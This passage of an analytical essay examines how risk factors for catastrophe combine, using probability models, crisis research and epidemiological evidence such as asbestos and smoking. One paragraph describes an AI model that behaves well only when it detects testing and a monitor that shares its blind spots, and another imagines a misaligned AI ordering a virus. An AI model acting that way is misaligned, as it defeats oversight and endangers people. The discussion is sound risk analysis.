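Events can also remove safeguards. The EA Forum's *Compound existential risk* defines a compound risk as one that arises from two or more distinct events. It gives a smaller-scale example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had caused planes to divert there, and the resulting congestion meant that planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. The attack therefore removed a safeguard against a quite different danger, as a second risk factor does in Baumann's argument. A single accident shows that this can happen, but is little evidence of how often it does.

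### Other ways for factors to combine

A model of catastrophe does not have to be about safeguards failing together. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model conjunctive if the disaster requires several conditions to hold at once, and disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough. In its examples from AI research, Joseph Carlsmith models existential risk from power-seeking AI as requiring six conditions to hold, whereas Nate Soares describes several conditions, any of which could cause a catastrophe.

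The safeguard model is closer to the conjunctive kind, since every remaining safeguard has to fail. Suppose instead that each factor has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe on its own, independently of the others. Two factors then give a risk of 51 per cent, three give 66 and four give 76, so four factors are only about 2.5 times as dangerous as one. Each added factor adds less risk than the last because it is more likely that another factor would have caused a catastrophe anyway.

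The effect here is always sub-additive. If each route has probability *s*, two factors give a risk of 1 − (1 − s)², which is s² less than the sum of the separate risks. With four factors, the risk is always less than four times the risk from one, though it gets closer to four times as the routes become less likely. For instance, if each route has a probability of 1 per cent, four factors give a risk of 3.94 per cent.

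This structure doesn't refute Baumann's argument, because the argument assumes that good conditions elsewhere in society can compensate for a factor, and here they can't. For example, fair politics and good policing don't help if a technology has a hidden flaw that destroys whoever uses it. How widely his argument applies depends on how many of the relevant dangers are like that, which could easily differ from one kind of s-risk to another.

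Compensation can also work perfectly up to a point and then fail completely. A building with four columns might stand on any three but fall when it loses a second, after which losing the other two makes no difference. Similarly, the risk might be 1 per cent with no factors or one, and 30 per cent with two or more. This example easily passes both of Baumann's tests, because the risk with either two or four factors is thirty times the risk with one. But the third and fourth factors add no risk.

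In such a society, the same two factors can be super-additive or sub-additive, depending on whether other factors are already present. Adding polarisation and weak law enforcement to a world with no other factors gives 30 − 1 − 1 + 1, or plus 29 percentage points. If the world already has a third factor, either of the two is enough to raise the risk to 30 per cent, and the same calculation gives 30 − 30 − 30 + 1, or minus 29. Baumann describes risk as scaling super-linearly, which suggests a curve that gets steeper with each factor. Neither of his tests would establish that, because each compares only two points on the curve.

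A general model covers all of these cases if we assume that a given combination of factors either leads to catastrophe or does not. In *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures*, VanderWeele and Richardson (2012) develop a model in which an outcome has several possible sets of causes, each sufficient to bring it about. In a minimal set, every member is needed. The philosopher J. L. Mackie similarly argued that a cause is usually just one necessary part of a set that is sufficient for the effect, though other sets would also have been sufficient.

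If a catastrophe requires all four factors, there is one minimal set of four. If each factor is enough by itself, there are four sets of one. If any two are enough, there are six sets of two. A society might have a mixture of these.

VanderWeele and Richardson show that two different lists of causes can predict the same outcome for every combination of factors. So even knowing which combinations lead to catastrophe would not always reveal which factors act together, and for civilisation-scale risks we know far less than that.

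### The ceiling on probability

A probability can't be more than 1. If one factor gives a risk of more than 25 per cent, four factors cannot more than quadruple it, and if one factor gives 50 per cent or more, two cannot more than double it. The safeguard model stays within this limit because it starts from the worst world and works down. A model that starts from the best world and works up can exceed it. For example, if the baseline risk is 10 per cent and each factor doubles it, four factors give a risk of 160 per cent. Models that work with odds, such as the logistic model, avoid this problem.

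Baumann's 2019 statement can hold despite the ceiling because it covers the amount of suffering as well as its likelihood. The 2022 statement is only about likelihood, so this defense doesn't apply to it.

The ceiling can matter even when the annual risk is small, because risk accumulates over longer periods. Suppose the risk is 0.1 per cent a year with no factors, 0.5 per cent with one and 2.5 per cent with four, and that it stays constant from year to year. Over a single year, the risk with four factors is five times the risk with one, and the joint rise of 2.4 percentage points is more than the 1.6 points from adding four separate rises of 0.4. Over a century, the three risks are about 10, 39 and 92 per cent, so the risk with four factors is only 2.3 times the risk with one. The joint rise is about 83 points, while the four separate rises add up to about 120, so the effect has gone from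 super-additive to sub-additive.

Only the length of exposure changes in this example. Claims about how risk grows should therefore specify a period, but neither of Baumann's statements does. He is concerned with the very long run, where this omission matters most. Over a long enough period, even a modest annual risk makes a catastrophe almost certain, and additional factors can then do little more than hasten or worsen it.

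### How many factors are there?

The results of both of Baumann's tests depend on how one divides up the factors. In the safeguard model, if *a* is 0.4, a world with all four factors is 4.6 times as dangerous as a world that is only polarised. It passes the 2019 test because the ratio is more than four. If one splits "lack of efforts" into its three causes, which makes six factors, the same world fails because the ratio is still 4.6 but has to be more than six.

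Merging factors makes the test easier to pass. If we count lack of efforts and inadequate security as a single factor called bad governance, there are only three factors, and a ratio of 4.6 passes comfortably. I think this is a serious problem for any claim of the form "*n* factors are more than *n* times as bad", because relabelling the factors can change the answer.

Super-additivity also depends on how one counts the factors, but less so. With *a* at 0.4 and P₄ at 40 per cent, one factor raises the risk by about 3.5 percentage points above baseline and all four raise it by about 35. If any one of the three causes is enough to ruin prevention completely, each has the full effect of "lack of efforts", and the six separate rises add up to about 21 points. This counts the same damage three times, but the total is still well below 35. Counted this way, the list would need eleven entries before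 the effect stopped being super-additive.

One possible solution is to count safeguards instead, and to treat two factors as one if they disable the same safeguard. This is sensible because, in Baumann's argument, losing safeguards raises the risk. It works less well if the safeguards overlap or if some of them haven't been identified.

The list matters because, according to VanderWeele and Richardson, a sufficient set of causes is minimal only relative to the factors under consideration. The following case resembles one of their abstract examples. A dangerous technology leads to catastrophe unless an inspectorate stops it, and polarisation paralyses the inspectorate. If the analysis includes all three factors, technology and polarisation are together sufficient for catastrophe, but neither is sufficient alone. If the analysis leaves out the inspectorate and the society never had one, technology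 is sufficient alone and polarisation is irrelevant.

Polarisation does additional harm only where it can stop something useful from working. Two careful researchers could therefore disagree about whether technology and polarisation interact, and each could be right about the society they studied.

### Which single factor?

Counting factors also treats them as interchangeable, although some matter far more than others. An invented example from VanderWeele and Knol shows the problem with just two factors. The risk is 2 per cent with neither factor, 4 per cent with only the weaker one, 5 per cent with only the stronger one and 10 per cent with both. The risk with both is two and a half times the risk with the weaker factor alone, which passes the 2022 test, but exactly twice the risk with the stronger factor alone, which fails it.

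The difference could be much greater for Baumann's list, because it includes advanced technology. Suppose that the absence of advanced technology averts catastrophe 99 per cent of the time, the absence of each of the other three factors averts it 30 per cent of the time, and P₄ is 40 per cent. A world with only advanced technology then has a risk of 13.7 per cent, and a world with only polarisation has a risk of about 0.2 per cent. The world with all four factors is 2.9 times as dangerous as the first and about 200 times as dangerous as the second.

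Averaging the four single-factor worlds doesn't solve the problem. Their average risk is about 3.6 per cent, and the worst world is 11 times as dangerous as that, almost entirely because three of the four lack the technology to do much harm. The ratio therefore only seems to confirm Baumann's guess.

Technology can make risk grow faster than the number of factors across the whole list, even when risk grows more slowly than the number of the other factors. As the EA Forum entry notes, real disasters can combine conjunctive and disjunctive conditions. Suppose that an s-risk requires advanced technology, and that each of the other three factors then has an independent 30 per cent chance of causing one. No factor can cause an s-risk alone, so all four together pass the 2019 test whichever comparison one chooses. But in a world that already has the technology, the risk is 30 per cent with one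 of the other factors, 51 per cent with two and 66 per cent with three, so each new factor adds less than the one before.

With technology held fixed, the comparison is between worlds with all three of the other problems and worlds with just one. In the safeguard model, the ratio of their risks is 1/(1 − a)², which is more than three if *a* is above about 0.42. This threshold is slightly higher than the 0.37 of the 2019 test, and it is more relevant for anybody who expects advanced technology to arrive whatever happens to the other three factors.

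## How do risk factors strengthen one another?

One risk factor may make another more likely, two crises may compete for the same resources, a common cause may disable several safeguards at once, and damage may spread from one system to others that depend on it. The safeguard model omits these interactions because it assumes that each factor removes only its own safeguard and leaves the rest of society as it was.

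Not all of these mechanisms make a combination of factors worse than the sum of its parts, though writers on interacting crises often fail to distinguish them. Causal links between factors mostly make bad combinations more frequent. A common cause can make a single factor so harmful that a second adds little.

### One factor makes another more likely

One risk factor can lead to others. For example, a civil conflict could help a malevolent person gain power, because frightened people are more willing to follow a ruthless leader, and that leader could then shut down every effort to prevent s-risks.

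Suppose the chance of such a conflict is 20 per cent, and the chance of a malevolent leader is 10 per cent in peacetime but 40 per cent during a conflict. The two then coincide 8 per cent of the time. If they were just as common but unconnected, they would coincide only 3.2 per cent of the time. Ord doubted that "double catastrophes" matter much unless something links the two events, as it does here.

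However, one risk factor can make another more likely without making the combination of the two any worse. Suppose the baseline risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent, and that conflict and a malevolent leader each add 2 percentage points whether or not the other is present. The risk with both is 5 per cent, so the two don't interact. If conflict also makes a malevolent leader 30 percentage points more likely, it adds another 0.6 points of risk on average, for a total of 2.6. Someone who added that 2.6 to the leader's 2 would expect a joint rise of 4.6 points, and would mistake the actual rise of 4 for a sub-additive effect.

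Research on "polycrisis" is largely about how one crisis leads to another. The complexity theorists Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word for a tangle of global problems, and it became popular after the World Economic Forum's meeting in January 2023. In *Global polycrisis*, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) try to develop it into a theory that distinguishes between stresses, triggers and crises. A stress is a slow process, such as growing debt or inequality, that weakens whatever normally keeps a system stable. A trigger is a sudden event, often local and hard to predict, that pushes the weakened system out of its usual state. The crisis is the harmful period of instability that follows. In the 2008 financial crisis, for example, the stresses included a growing trade in opaque securities based on overvalued houses, and the trigger was the collapse of the investment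 bank Lehman Brothers.

Most of Baumann's risk factors are stresses in this sense. Polarisation can last for decades without a disaster and then turn a disputed election into a civil war. The harm a factor does therefore depends partly on whether a trigger occurs while the factor is present.

Lawrence and colleagues describe several ways that trouble in one system can cause trouble in another. A stress in one system can produce a trigger in another. For example, as the climate warms and habitats change, people come into contact with unfamiliar animals, which makes it more likely that a new virus will cross over and start a pandemic. A crisis can also worsen a stress elsewhere, as when Covid-19 increased inequality.

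Lawrence and colleagues worry most about feedback loops. In one of their examples, economic turmoil helps populist leaders to power. These leaders weaken the rule of law, encourage nationalism and cut ties with the world economy. This causes more turmoil, which they can blame on foreigners. Lawrence and colleagues think this has happened over the past decade in countries as varied as Venezuela, Turkey and Sri Lanka. Programmable Mutter's *When the polycrisis hits the omnishambles, what comes next?* gives climate change as another starting point, since it may increase migration across borders and so lead to crises of democracy.

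A loop like this can level off or keep growing, depending on its strength. If each unit of economic turmoil eventually produced enough nationalism to cause another 0.3 units of turmoil, the second round would add 0.3, the third 0.09, and so on, and the total would settle at about 1.4 units. If each unit instead caused another 1.1, turmoil would keep growing until something outside the loop stopped it. Lawrence and colleagues draw their loops without estimating how strong they are, so their diagrams can't distinguish between the two cases.

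### Two crises compete for the same capacity

A society has a limited number of nurses, engineers and competent ministers, and a limited amount of money. Suppose it can supply 10 units of emergency response, and each of two crises needs 6. It can fully respond to either crisis alone, but if both happen at once they need 12 units, 2 more than it can supply.

Unlike a causal link between factors, this is a true super-additive effect. Its size depends on how much capacity the society has:

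| Capacity | Unmet need with one crisis | Unmet need with both | Excess over the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The extra harm from two crises happening together is largest in a society that can cope with exactly one. In a society with no capacity, neither crisis can use up resources needed for the other, so two are just twice as bad as one. A society with 12 units of capacity can handle both. The same two crises could therefore be strongly super-additive in a country with moderate capacity and only additive in a failed state, even though the failed state suffers far more.

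Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Synchronous failure*, build a theory of global crises around a similar idea. They call a system overloaded when the stress on it exceeds its capacity to cope. Stress may build for years with little visible effect until it exceeds capacity and the system changes abruptly, a pattern they call "long fuse big bang". Capacity can also fall while stress is rising. As electrical grids, supply chains and financial markets become more connected, they become harder to understand, and the people who run them have more decisions to make.

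Homer-Dixon and colleagues don't use "multiplicative" and "additive" as epidemiologists do. They call stresses multiplicative if each is necessary for overload, as an insect-borne disease needs both a pathogen and an insect to carry it, and additive if any one of them could cause overload by itself. In the table, the demands of the two crises add up, 6 plus 6, but the harms don't, because capacity absorbs the first few units of demand. One therefore can't infer how the harms combine from how the stresses combine.

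Two crises compete only if they overlap or the second arrives before society has recovered from the first. Risk factors that last for decades easily meet this condition. A shortage of attention may matter more than a shortage of supplies. Lawrence and colleagues point out that an international security crisis can worsen climate change by diverting attention and resources from it. Baumann's "lack of efforts" to prevent s-risks could arise the same way, even if nobody decided that s-risks were unimportant.

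A crisis can destroy capacity as well as use it up. In another of Lawrence and colleagues' examples, a pandemic sets off a crisis in the healthcare system, which then makes the pandemic worse. If the first crisis in the table also put 3 of the 10 units out of action, the unmet need with both crises would be 5 instead of 2. The remaining 7 units would still be enough for the first crisis alone, so observers might not notice the lost capacity until the second crisis arrived.

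### A common cause disables several safeguards

Suppose a society has three safeguards, each of which fails 10 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time. Now suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of an event that disables all of them, and that each safeguard still fails 10 per cent of the time overall. The chance that all three fail rises to about 2.05 per cent, roughly twenty times as high, but inspecting the safeguards one at a time would not reveal the increase.

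A fourth safeguard of the same kind would cut the risk tenfold if failures were independent, but only from about 2.05 to 2.00 per cent with the common cause.

Both groups of crisis researchers give reasons to expect common causes. Lawrence and colleagues note that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the resulting sanctions triggered both energy and food crises, and that ageing populations need more healthcare while leaving fewer workers to pay for it. Homer-Dixon and colleagues argue that the world's institutions and technologies are becoming more alike, because competition rewards whatever is most efficient and removes parts that seem redundant. Countries that use the same software, crops and financial models are likely to share the same weaknesses.

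Common causes weaken the first step of Baumann's argument, even though they may seem to support it. If one factor, such as a regional war, disables most of the safeguards by itself, the remaining ones can do little to compensate, and a second factor can add little further risk. Common causes are therefore a reason to worry more about worlds with one risk factor, and they may narrow the gap in risk between those worlds and worlds with four.

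When developers of artificial intelligence rely on several imperfect safeguards at once, the safeguards might all fail for the same reason. Suppose a company trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, tests it before release, and uses a second model to monitor it afterwards. If the first model can tell a test from ordinary use and behaves well only in tests, then good results are weak evidence that the training worked. If the company trained the monitor on similar data, the monitor may make the same mistakes as the first model. A safeguard that works differently, such as keeping the system away from laboratory equipment, would probably help more than another test.

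AI could also be a common cause of failures elsewhere. An early paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), proposed that already documented effects of AI could magnify other existential risks, even if nobody ever built a system with human-level general intelligence. Its clearest example is rivalry between states. If governments come to believe they are in an AI arms race, they may cooperate less, skimp on safety, invest in autonomous weapons and neglect other existential risks. The belief could have these effects even if it began as a mistake.

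They also discuss technology companies that have become hard for governments to regulate. In 2021, Australia proposed to make platforms pay for the news they distributed. Facebook responded by restricting Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. A government that struggles to enforce a rule about news may also struggle to regulate more dangerous things.

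Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call their paper a position paper and present its main claim as a hypothesis. They acknowledge that AI could also help people address existential risks, but deliberately leave out most of its benefits. They therefore show how AI might worsen other risks, but not whether it does so on balance.

### Damage spreads through dependent systems

After a disaster has begun, it can also spread from one system to another. Farms need fuel, cities need food from farms, and banks need other banks to repay them. When one system fails, those that depend on it may fail too, even if they had no problems of their own and could easily handle ordinary trouble. Homer-Dixon and colleagues call this a "ramifying cascade". They think such cascades are becoming more common because modern systems are densely connected and pass on shocks quickly.

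Homer-Dixon and colleagues' main evidence is two case studies from 2008. In the first, the price of oil rose from $90 a barrel in January to nearly $150 in June. American petrol passed $4 a gallon in early June, which made distant suburbs too expensive for people with precarious finances and long commutes. They suggest that the resulting mortgage defaults helped to set off the financial crisis, because banks around the world held securities based on those mortgages. After Lehman Brothers collapsed, banks could no longer judge each other's finances and stopped doing business together.

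In the second case, the average world price of food nearly doubled between 2006 and mid-2008. Expensive oil made farming more costly and encouraged farmers to grow crops for biofuel instead of food. Grain stocks were already low when drought struck Australia. Several countries, including India and Vietnam, then banned food exports to protect their own people, which drove prices even higher. Riots broke out in dozens of poor countries.

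The food case is more convincing than the financial one, because the links between oil and food are easy to see in farmers' costs and land use. Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about what triggered the financial crisis. They cite evidence from five American metropolitan areas that house prices in 2007 tended to rise slightly near city centres but fall where commutes were long. This evidence fits their account, but it can't show that the oil price spike of June 2008 triggered the crisis, because it covers 2007.

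Neither case shows whether crises usually spread, because Homer-Dixon and colleagues chose both to illustrate a framework. A fair test would also need to include shocks that stayed where they began. They suggest a similar approach, in which researchers would search a list of all the crises of the past century for trends.

Lawrence and colleagues describe the harms of a polycrisis as "different from, and usually greater than, the sum" of the harms that the crises would have caused separately, but this is part of how they explain the concept, not something they measured. Measuring it would require estimating how much harm the pandemic would have done without the war, and the war without the pandemic. They say that today's crises are certainly connected but that exactly how remains unclear. They also criticise the World Economic Forum's maps of global risks, which rely on surveys and show which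 risks tend to appear together, not which ones cause others. The maps also leave out pairs where one risk makes the other less likely, so they can't be used to determine whether risks mostly worsen one another.

### When connections help and when they hurt

Connections between systems can make failures rarer but larger. A hundred ladders tied together are much less likely to fall than a single ladder, but if they fall, they all fall at once. In 2015, Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi proved a similar result about banks, that dense links between them absorb small shocks but spread large ones.

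As a simplified example, suppose there are ten banks, each of which can lose 2 units of money before it fails. A failed bank passes any losses beyond those 2 units on, in equal shares, to the banks it is linked to. We can compare a network in which every bank is linked to all the others with one made up of two separate groups of five.

| | All ten banks linked | Two separate groups of five |
|---|---|---|
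| One bank loses 12 | 1 bank fails | 5 banks fail |
| One bank loses 30 | 10 banks fail | 5 banks fail |

With a loss of 12, the first bank absorbs 2 and passes on 10. Nine other banks can absorb that, at about 1.1 each, but four cannot, because their shares would be 2.5 and each can absorb only 2. With a loss of 30, the first bank passes on 28, which is too much even for nine others, so all ten banks fail. With separate groups, only five banks fail, but outside creditors, such as depositors, lose 20 units instead of 10 because fewer banks share the loss.

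The theorem covers more patterns of links than the example, but its assumptions are similar. It assumes that banks owe money to one another and to outside creditors, who get paid first. It also assumes that each bank is owed as much by other banks as it owes them, that these debts are large, and that the pattern of links is fixed. The turning point comes when the shock exceeds the combined spare funds of all the banks, which total 20 in the example. Fixed links are the hardest assumption to accept, because banks cut their links in a panic in 2008. The theorem also leaves out central banks, which can add money from outside.

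The example also shows how two shocks combine. Suppose two banks each lose 12 units. In the fully linked network, either loss alone destroys one bank, but together they exceed the 20 units of spare funds and destroy all ten banks. The effect is super-additive, since ten is far more than the sum of two. In the divided network, either loss alone destroys the five banks in its group. Two losses in different groups destroy ten banks, which is exactly the sum. Two losses in the same group destroy only five, so the effect is sub-additive.

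Dense links therefore make combinations of shocks look worse partly because they make single shocks much milder. With one loss of 12, four banks survive in the fully linked network that would fail in the divided one. With two such losses, more banks fail in the fully linked network only if both losses would have hit the same group in the divided one. If single losses are much more common than double ones, fewer banks fail on average in the fully linked network, although only that network has a super-additive effect. This makes the excess of joint harm over separate harms a poor measure of how dangerous a system is.

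### Threats that are fatal only together

Species close to extinction have often suffered from several threats at once. Rhinos face poaching and habitat loss. The black-footed ferret lost much of its habitat, and also much of its food when hunting and plague reduced the number of prairie dogs.

The term "combination existential risk" applies the same idea to humanity. It describes threats that together might cause extinction even if none could alone. For instance, a nuclear war might kill everyone outside New Zealand. The survivors would struggle to adapt, and a pandemic and several natural disasters might then leave too few of them to recover. Ecologists call it an Allee effect when a population does worse because it is small, for example because its members can no longer find mates or cooperate.

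Such a threshold can make two disasters fatal together even if neither makes the other deadlier. Suppose a population of 1,000 needs at least 300 members to recover, and each of two disasters kills 60 per cent of those alive. The population recovers from one disaster, which leaves 400 survivors, but dies out after two in quick succession, which leave only 160. As with the response capacity in the earlier example, the first disaster uses up most of the margin.

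The term also covers other mechanisms. Climate change might raise international tensions and so make a world war that wipes out humanity more likely. Or a misaligned AI system might order a virus from a laboratory that fails to recognise what it is making. That catastrophe requires both failures, so preventing either would avert it. These scenarios help identify risks that a list of single causes would miss, but they don't show how likely the combinations are. Ord's objection still applies to the New Zealand case, unless the war itself makes the pandemic more likely or harder to survive.

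### Buffers and offsetting crises

Sceptics argue that crises often relieve one another and that societies absorb them well. Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, argues that the mechanisms that counter one problem often counter others too. He notes that the New Deal fought the Depression and also gave the United States a system of social insurance that it had long needed. The Second World War led to decolonisation and a new global economic system, and the 2008 financial crisis led to infrastructure spending and Obamacare. Smith calls this a "polysolution". James (2024) similarly argues that periods of many crises are nothing new and tend to produce innovations that increase prosperity and security.

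Some of the best evidence for this view comes from researchers who worry about crises. According to Homer-Dixon and colleagues, the financial crisis reduced demand for oil so sharply that the price fell by nearly $100 a barrel in three months, ending the price shock that had supposedly helped to cause the financial crisis. Farmers also responded to the food crisis, and production in the main wheat- and maize-exporting countries rose by 25 to 30 per cent the following year. *The Polycrisis*, a Phenomenal World newsletter, describes the American and Israeli war on Iran as an enormous shock to commodity supplies, but also reports that the war is speeding up the move to cleaner energy.

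Lawrence and colleagues accept that one crisis can dampen another, as when a stock market crash knocks out a communication system and so slows down panicking investors. They consider such cases occasional and think loops that make crises worse are the real danger. However, they don't count either kind, so their judgement about which is more common is no better supported than Smith's.

Smith's historical examples also have weaknesses. The settlement after the Second World War may have been a great improvement, but it came too late for the tens of millions of people the war killed. A reform that follows a crisis can reduce only the harm of later ones. The examples also come from countries that survived and had the means to rebuild. In reply to a similar objection, Homer-Dixon and colleagues say that societies often fail to take the opportunities that crises create, or take them in ways that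 don't last. They describe the present century as a race between worsening problems and an improving ability to solve them, and say that nobody can be sure of the result.

Some offsets also last only as long as somebody maintains them. Sulphate particles in the air reflect sunlight and offset part of the warming that greenhouse gases cause. If governments sprayed these particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, and a war then stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise very quickly. The spraying would therefore reduce the harm from climate change in peacetime but increase the harm a war would cause.

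The main reply to Smith is that buffers are finite. Buffers that go unused for years look wasteful, and by 2008 many countries had run down their grain reserves, assuming that efficient world markets made large food crises unlikely. Central banks did halt the financial crisis, but it took the largest coordinated intervention in their history, and they could not have been certain beforehand that it would be enough.

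Whether a buffer is general-purpose or specialised also affects how harms combine. Suppose a society keeps 5 units of capacity for each of two crises, and each crisis needs 6. One crisis leaves 1 unit unmet and both leave 2, so the harms add up. If the society pools its 10 units, one crisis leaves nothing unmet, but both still leave 2. Pooling helps with a single crisis and makes no difference when there are two, so Smith is right that flexible buffers are valuable. But pooling also makes the combined harm greater than the sum of the separate harms, which are now zero. A society that had faced only one crisis at a time would never have seen its pooled buffer run out.

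Smith's argument is weakest for crises that affect the whole world. Homer-Dixon and colleagues point out that past crises usually left other societies intact, and those societies could supply money, goods and knowledge for rebuilding. Their example of a crisis with clear geographical limits is the collapse of the Soviet Union. If a catastrophe overwhelmed every country at once, there would be no outside society to help.

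## Are combined risk factors worse than their sum in medicine, ecology and the fossil record?

Baumann's 2022 book compares risk factors for s-risks with those in medicine, the field with the best evidence on how such factors combine. Epidemiologists can compare thousands of people who have two risk factors with thousands who have one or neither. Ecologists make similar comparisons with animals and plants, and palaeontologists have tried it with mass extinctions. The medical evidence is fairly favourable to Baumann, but evidence from the other two fields is much less so.

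### Relative excess risk

A relative risk is the risk among people with some factor divided by the risk among people without it. With two factors, the people who have neither are the comparison group, so their relative risk is 1. If RR₁₀ and RR₀₁ are the relative risks with one factor and RR₁₁ is the relative risk with both, the relative excess risk due to interaction is

RERI = RR₁₁ − RR₁₀ − RR₀₁ + 1

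The relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI) is the excess risk from the earlier test for a super-additive effect, divided by the baseline risk. An RERI of 2 means the combination adds twice the baseline risk on top of what the two factors add separately. A negative RERI means the effect is sub-additive.

Suppose one factor doubles the risk of a disease and another triples it. If each has the same proportional effect whether or not the other is present, both together multiply the risk by 6, and the relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI) is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1, or 2. When relative risks multiply like this, the RERI equals (RR₁₀ − 1) × (RR₀₁ − 1), where RR₁₀ and RR₀₁ are the relative risks for each factor alone. This is positive if both factors raise the risk. Katsoulis and Bamia (2020), in *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors*, extend the result to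 any number of factors. They also show that if the joint effect is additive or less, it must be less than multiplicative.

As in the safeguard model, risk doesn't necessarily grow super-linearly when the effects of risk factors multiply. Two factors that each raise the risk by half would together multiply it by 2.25. The RERI is then 0.25, but going from one factor to two multiplies the risk by only 1.5.

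### Asbestos and smoking

The standard example of a super-additive effect comes from a cohort study, which follows a group of people over time. In 1979, Hammond and colleagues reported on lung cancer deaths among American insulation workers, many of whom both smoked and worked with asbestos. VCU's teaching page *Age Standardized Lung Cancer Death Rates* gives the yearly deaths per 100,000 people as 11 for people with neither exposure, 58 for asbestos workers who had never smoked, 123 for smokers who had not worked with asbestos, and 602 for asbestos workers who smoked.

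Asbestos alone added 47 lung cancer deaths and smoking alone added 112, but both together added 591, nearly four times the sum of 159. The review *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* calls this effect almost purely multiplicative, because asbestos increased deaths fivefold, smoking roughly tenfold, and the two together about fiftyfold.

Later estimates are much lower. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* (Ngamwong, Tangamornsuksan and colleagues, 2015) pooled seven cohort studies with about 65,000 participants and ten case-control studies with about 10,000. Case-control studies compare the past exposures of people who already have a disease with those of people who do not. They give odds ratios, which are close to relative risks when the disease is rare. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the others.

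| | Asbestos alone | Smoking alone | Both | RERI | Both relative to smoking alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulation workers, 1979 | 5.2 | 10.9 | 53.2 | 38.1 | 4.9 |
| Pooled cohort studies | 2.72 | 6.42 | 8.90 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Pooled case-control studies | 1.70 | 5.65 | 8.70 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

The RERI is positive in every row. All three studies pass Baumann's 2022 test when the comparison is with asbestos alone, but only the 1979 study passes when it is with smoking alone. In VanderWeele and Knol's invented example, the result could depend on which single factor was used for comparison, and the same is true here with real patients.

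In the pooled cohort studies, the joint effect is barely more than additive and about half what multiplying the separate effects would give. The pooled figures may be too low, because several of the case-control studies counted people who smoked up to 9 or even 14 cigarettes a day as non-smokers, which raises the risk in the comparison group and shrinks the ratios. Estimates of the risk from smoking alone also varied widely among the case-control studies. Ngamwong and colleagues give a surprisingly narrow range for the strength of the interaction in the cohort studies, given that the relative risk with both exposures could be from about 6 to 13.

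The amount of exposure also matters. A later study followed more than 2,000 asbestos-exposed workers and 50,000 others. According to Safety+Health's *Smoking, asbestos exposure ups workers’ lung cancer death risk*, the risk of dying from lung cancer was about 5 times the baseline in exposed non-smokers, 28 times in exposed smokers and 37 times in exposed smokers who also had asbestosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling the fibres. The review reports that the joint effect was additive for smoking and asbestos exposure alone, but more than additive for smoking and asbestosis. Baumann's list treats each factor as either present or absent, which would hide this difference.

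The largest recent analysis covers people with much lighter exposure. Olsson, Vermeulen and colleagues (2017), in *Exposure–Response Analyses of Asbestos and Lung Cancer Subtypes*, pooled 14 case-control studies from Europe and Canada, with 16,901 patients and 20,965 controls. In men, the joint effect of asbestos and smoking was more than additive for all the main types of lung cancer and consistent with the two risks multiplying. The pattern was similar in women, who had less exposure, but most estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from an additive effect.

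Exposure to asbestos at work raised the odds of lung cancer by only 24 per cent among the men in that analysis. Suppose smoking alone makes lung cancer ten times as likely, and the two effects multiply. The relative risk for a smoker exposed to asbestos is then 12.4 and the RERI is about 2.2, so the combined effect is clearly super-additive. But asbestos raises a smoker's risk by only about a quarter, because a weak second factor can't double the risk if the effects only multiply.

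Researchers have argued for decades about whether the effects of asbestos and smoking add or multiply. One review describes an analysis by Lee of 31 data sets, which found a more than additive effect in 30 of them and no overall departure from multiplication. *Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking*, a systematic review, found less support for multiplication. It lists two studies, one of them of miners in Quebec, that showed no interaction on either the additive or the multiplicative scale. Two harmful exposures can't fit both patterns exactly, so a study that finds no departure from either is probably too imprecise to tell them apart.

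The biology offers some support for Baumann's reasoning as well as his conclusion, because smoke may weaken one of the body's safeguards against asbestos, the lungs' ability to clear the fibres. In one comparison, smokers had about six times as much of one type of asbestos in their airway tissue as non-smokers, and about fifty times as much of another. A more recent experiment on mice found that smoke and asbestos together suppressed part of the immune response to the fibres, so that fewer were cleared. But the fibres may also pick up carcinogens from smoke and carry them into cells. That would make the combination worse without any safeguard failing, so a super-additive effect doesn't prove that compensation has been lost.

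### Heart attacks

INTERHEART, a case-control study in 52 countries, is closer to Baumann's claim because it covers more than two factors. It compared about 15,000 people who had had a heart attack with a similar number who had not. Slides from PHRI (2020), a research institute that worked on the study, give these odds ratios:

| Risk factors | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Smoking | 2.9 |
| Diabetes | 2.4 |
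| High blood pressure | 1.9 |
| Unfavourable balance of blood fats | 3.3 |
| The first three together | 13.0 |
| All four | 42.3 |
| All four, plus obesity | 68.5 |
| All of these, plus psychosocial factors | 182.9 |
| All nine factors in the study | 333.7 |

If we treat these as relative risks, the four separate rises add up to 6.5 times the baseline, while the joint rise is 41.3 times. Having all four factors is about 13 times as dangerous as having the worst one alone. This easily passes Baumann's 2019 test.

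The product of the four separate odds ratios is 43.6, very close to the 42.3 for all four combined. However, this match probably comes from the statistical model, so we can't count it as independent evidence that the effects multiply. Models of this kind usually multiply the odds ratios unless the researchers add terms for interactions. Few people have all nine factors and none of the protection, so the estimates at that end of the table also depend heavily on the model.

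Large odds ratios also overstate the increase in risk. If people with none of the nine factors had a 1 per cent chance of a heart attack over some period, an odds ratio of 333.7 would correspond to a chance of about 77 per cent, which is 77 times the baseline risk rather than 334 times.

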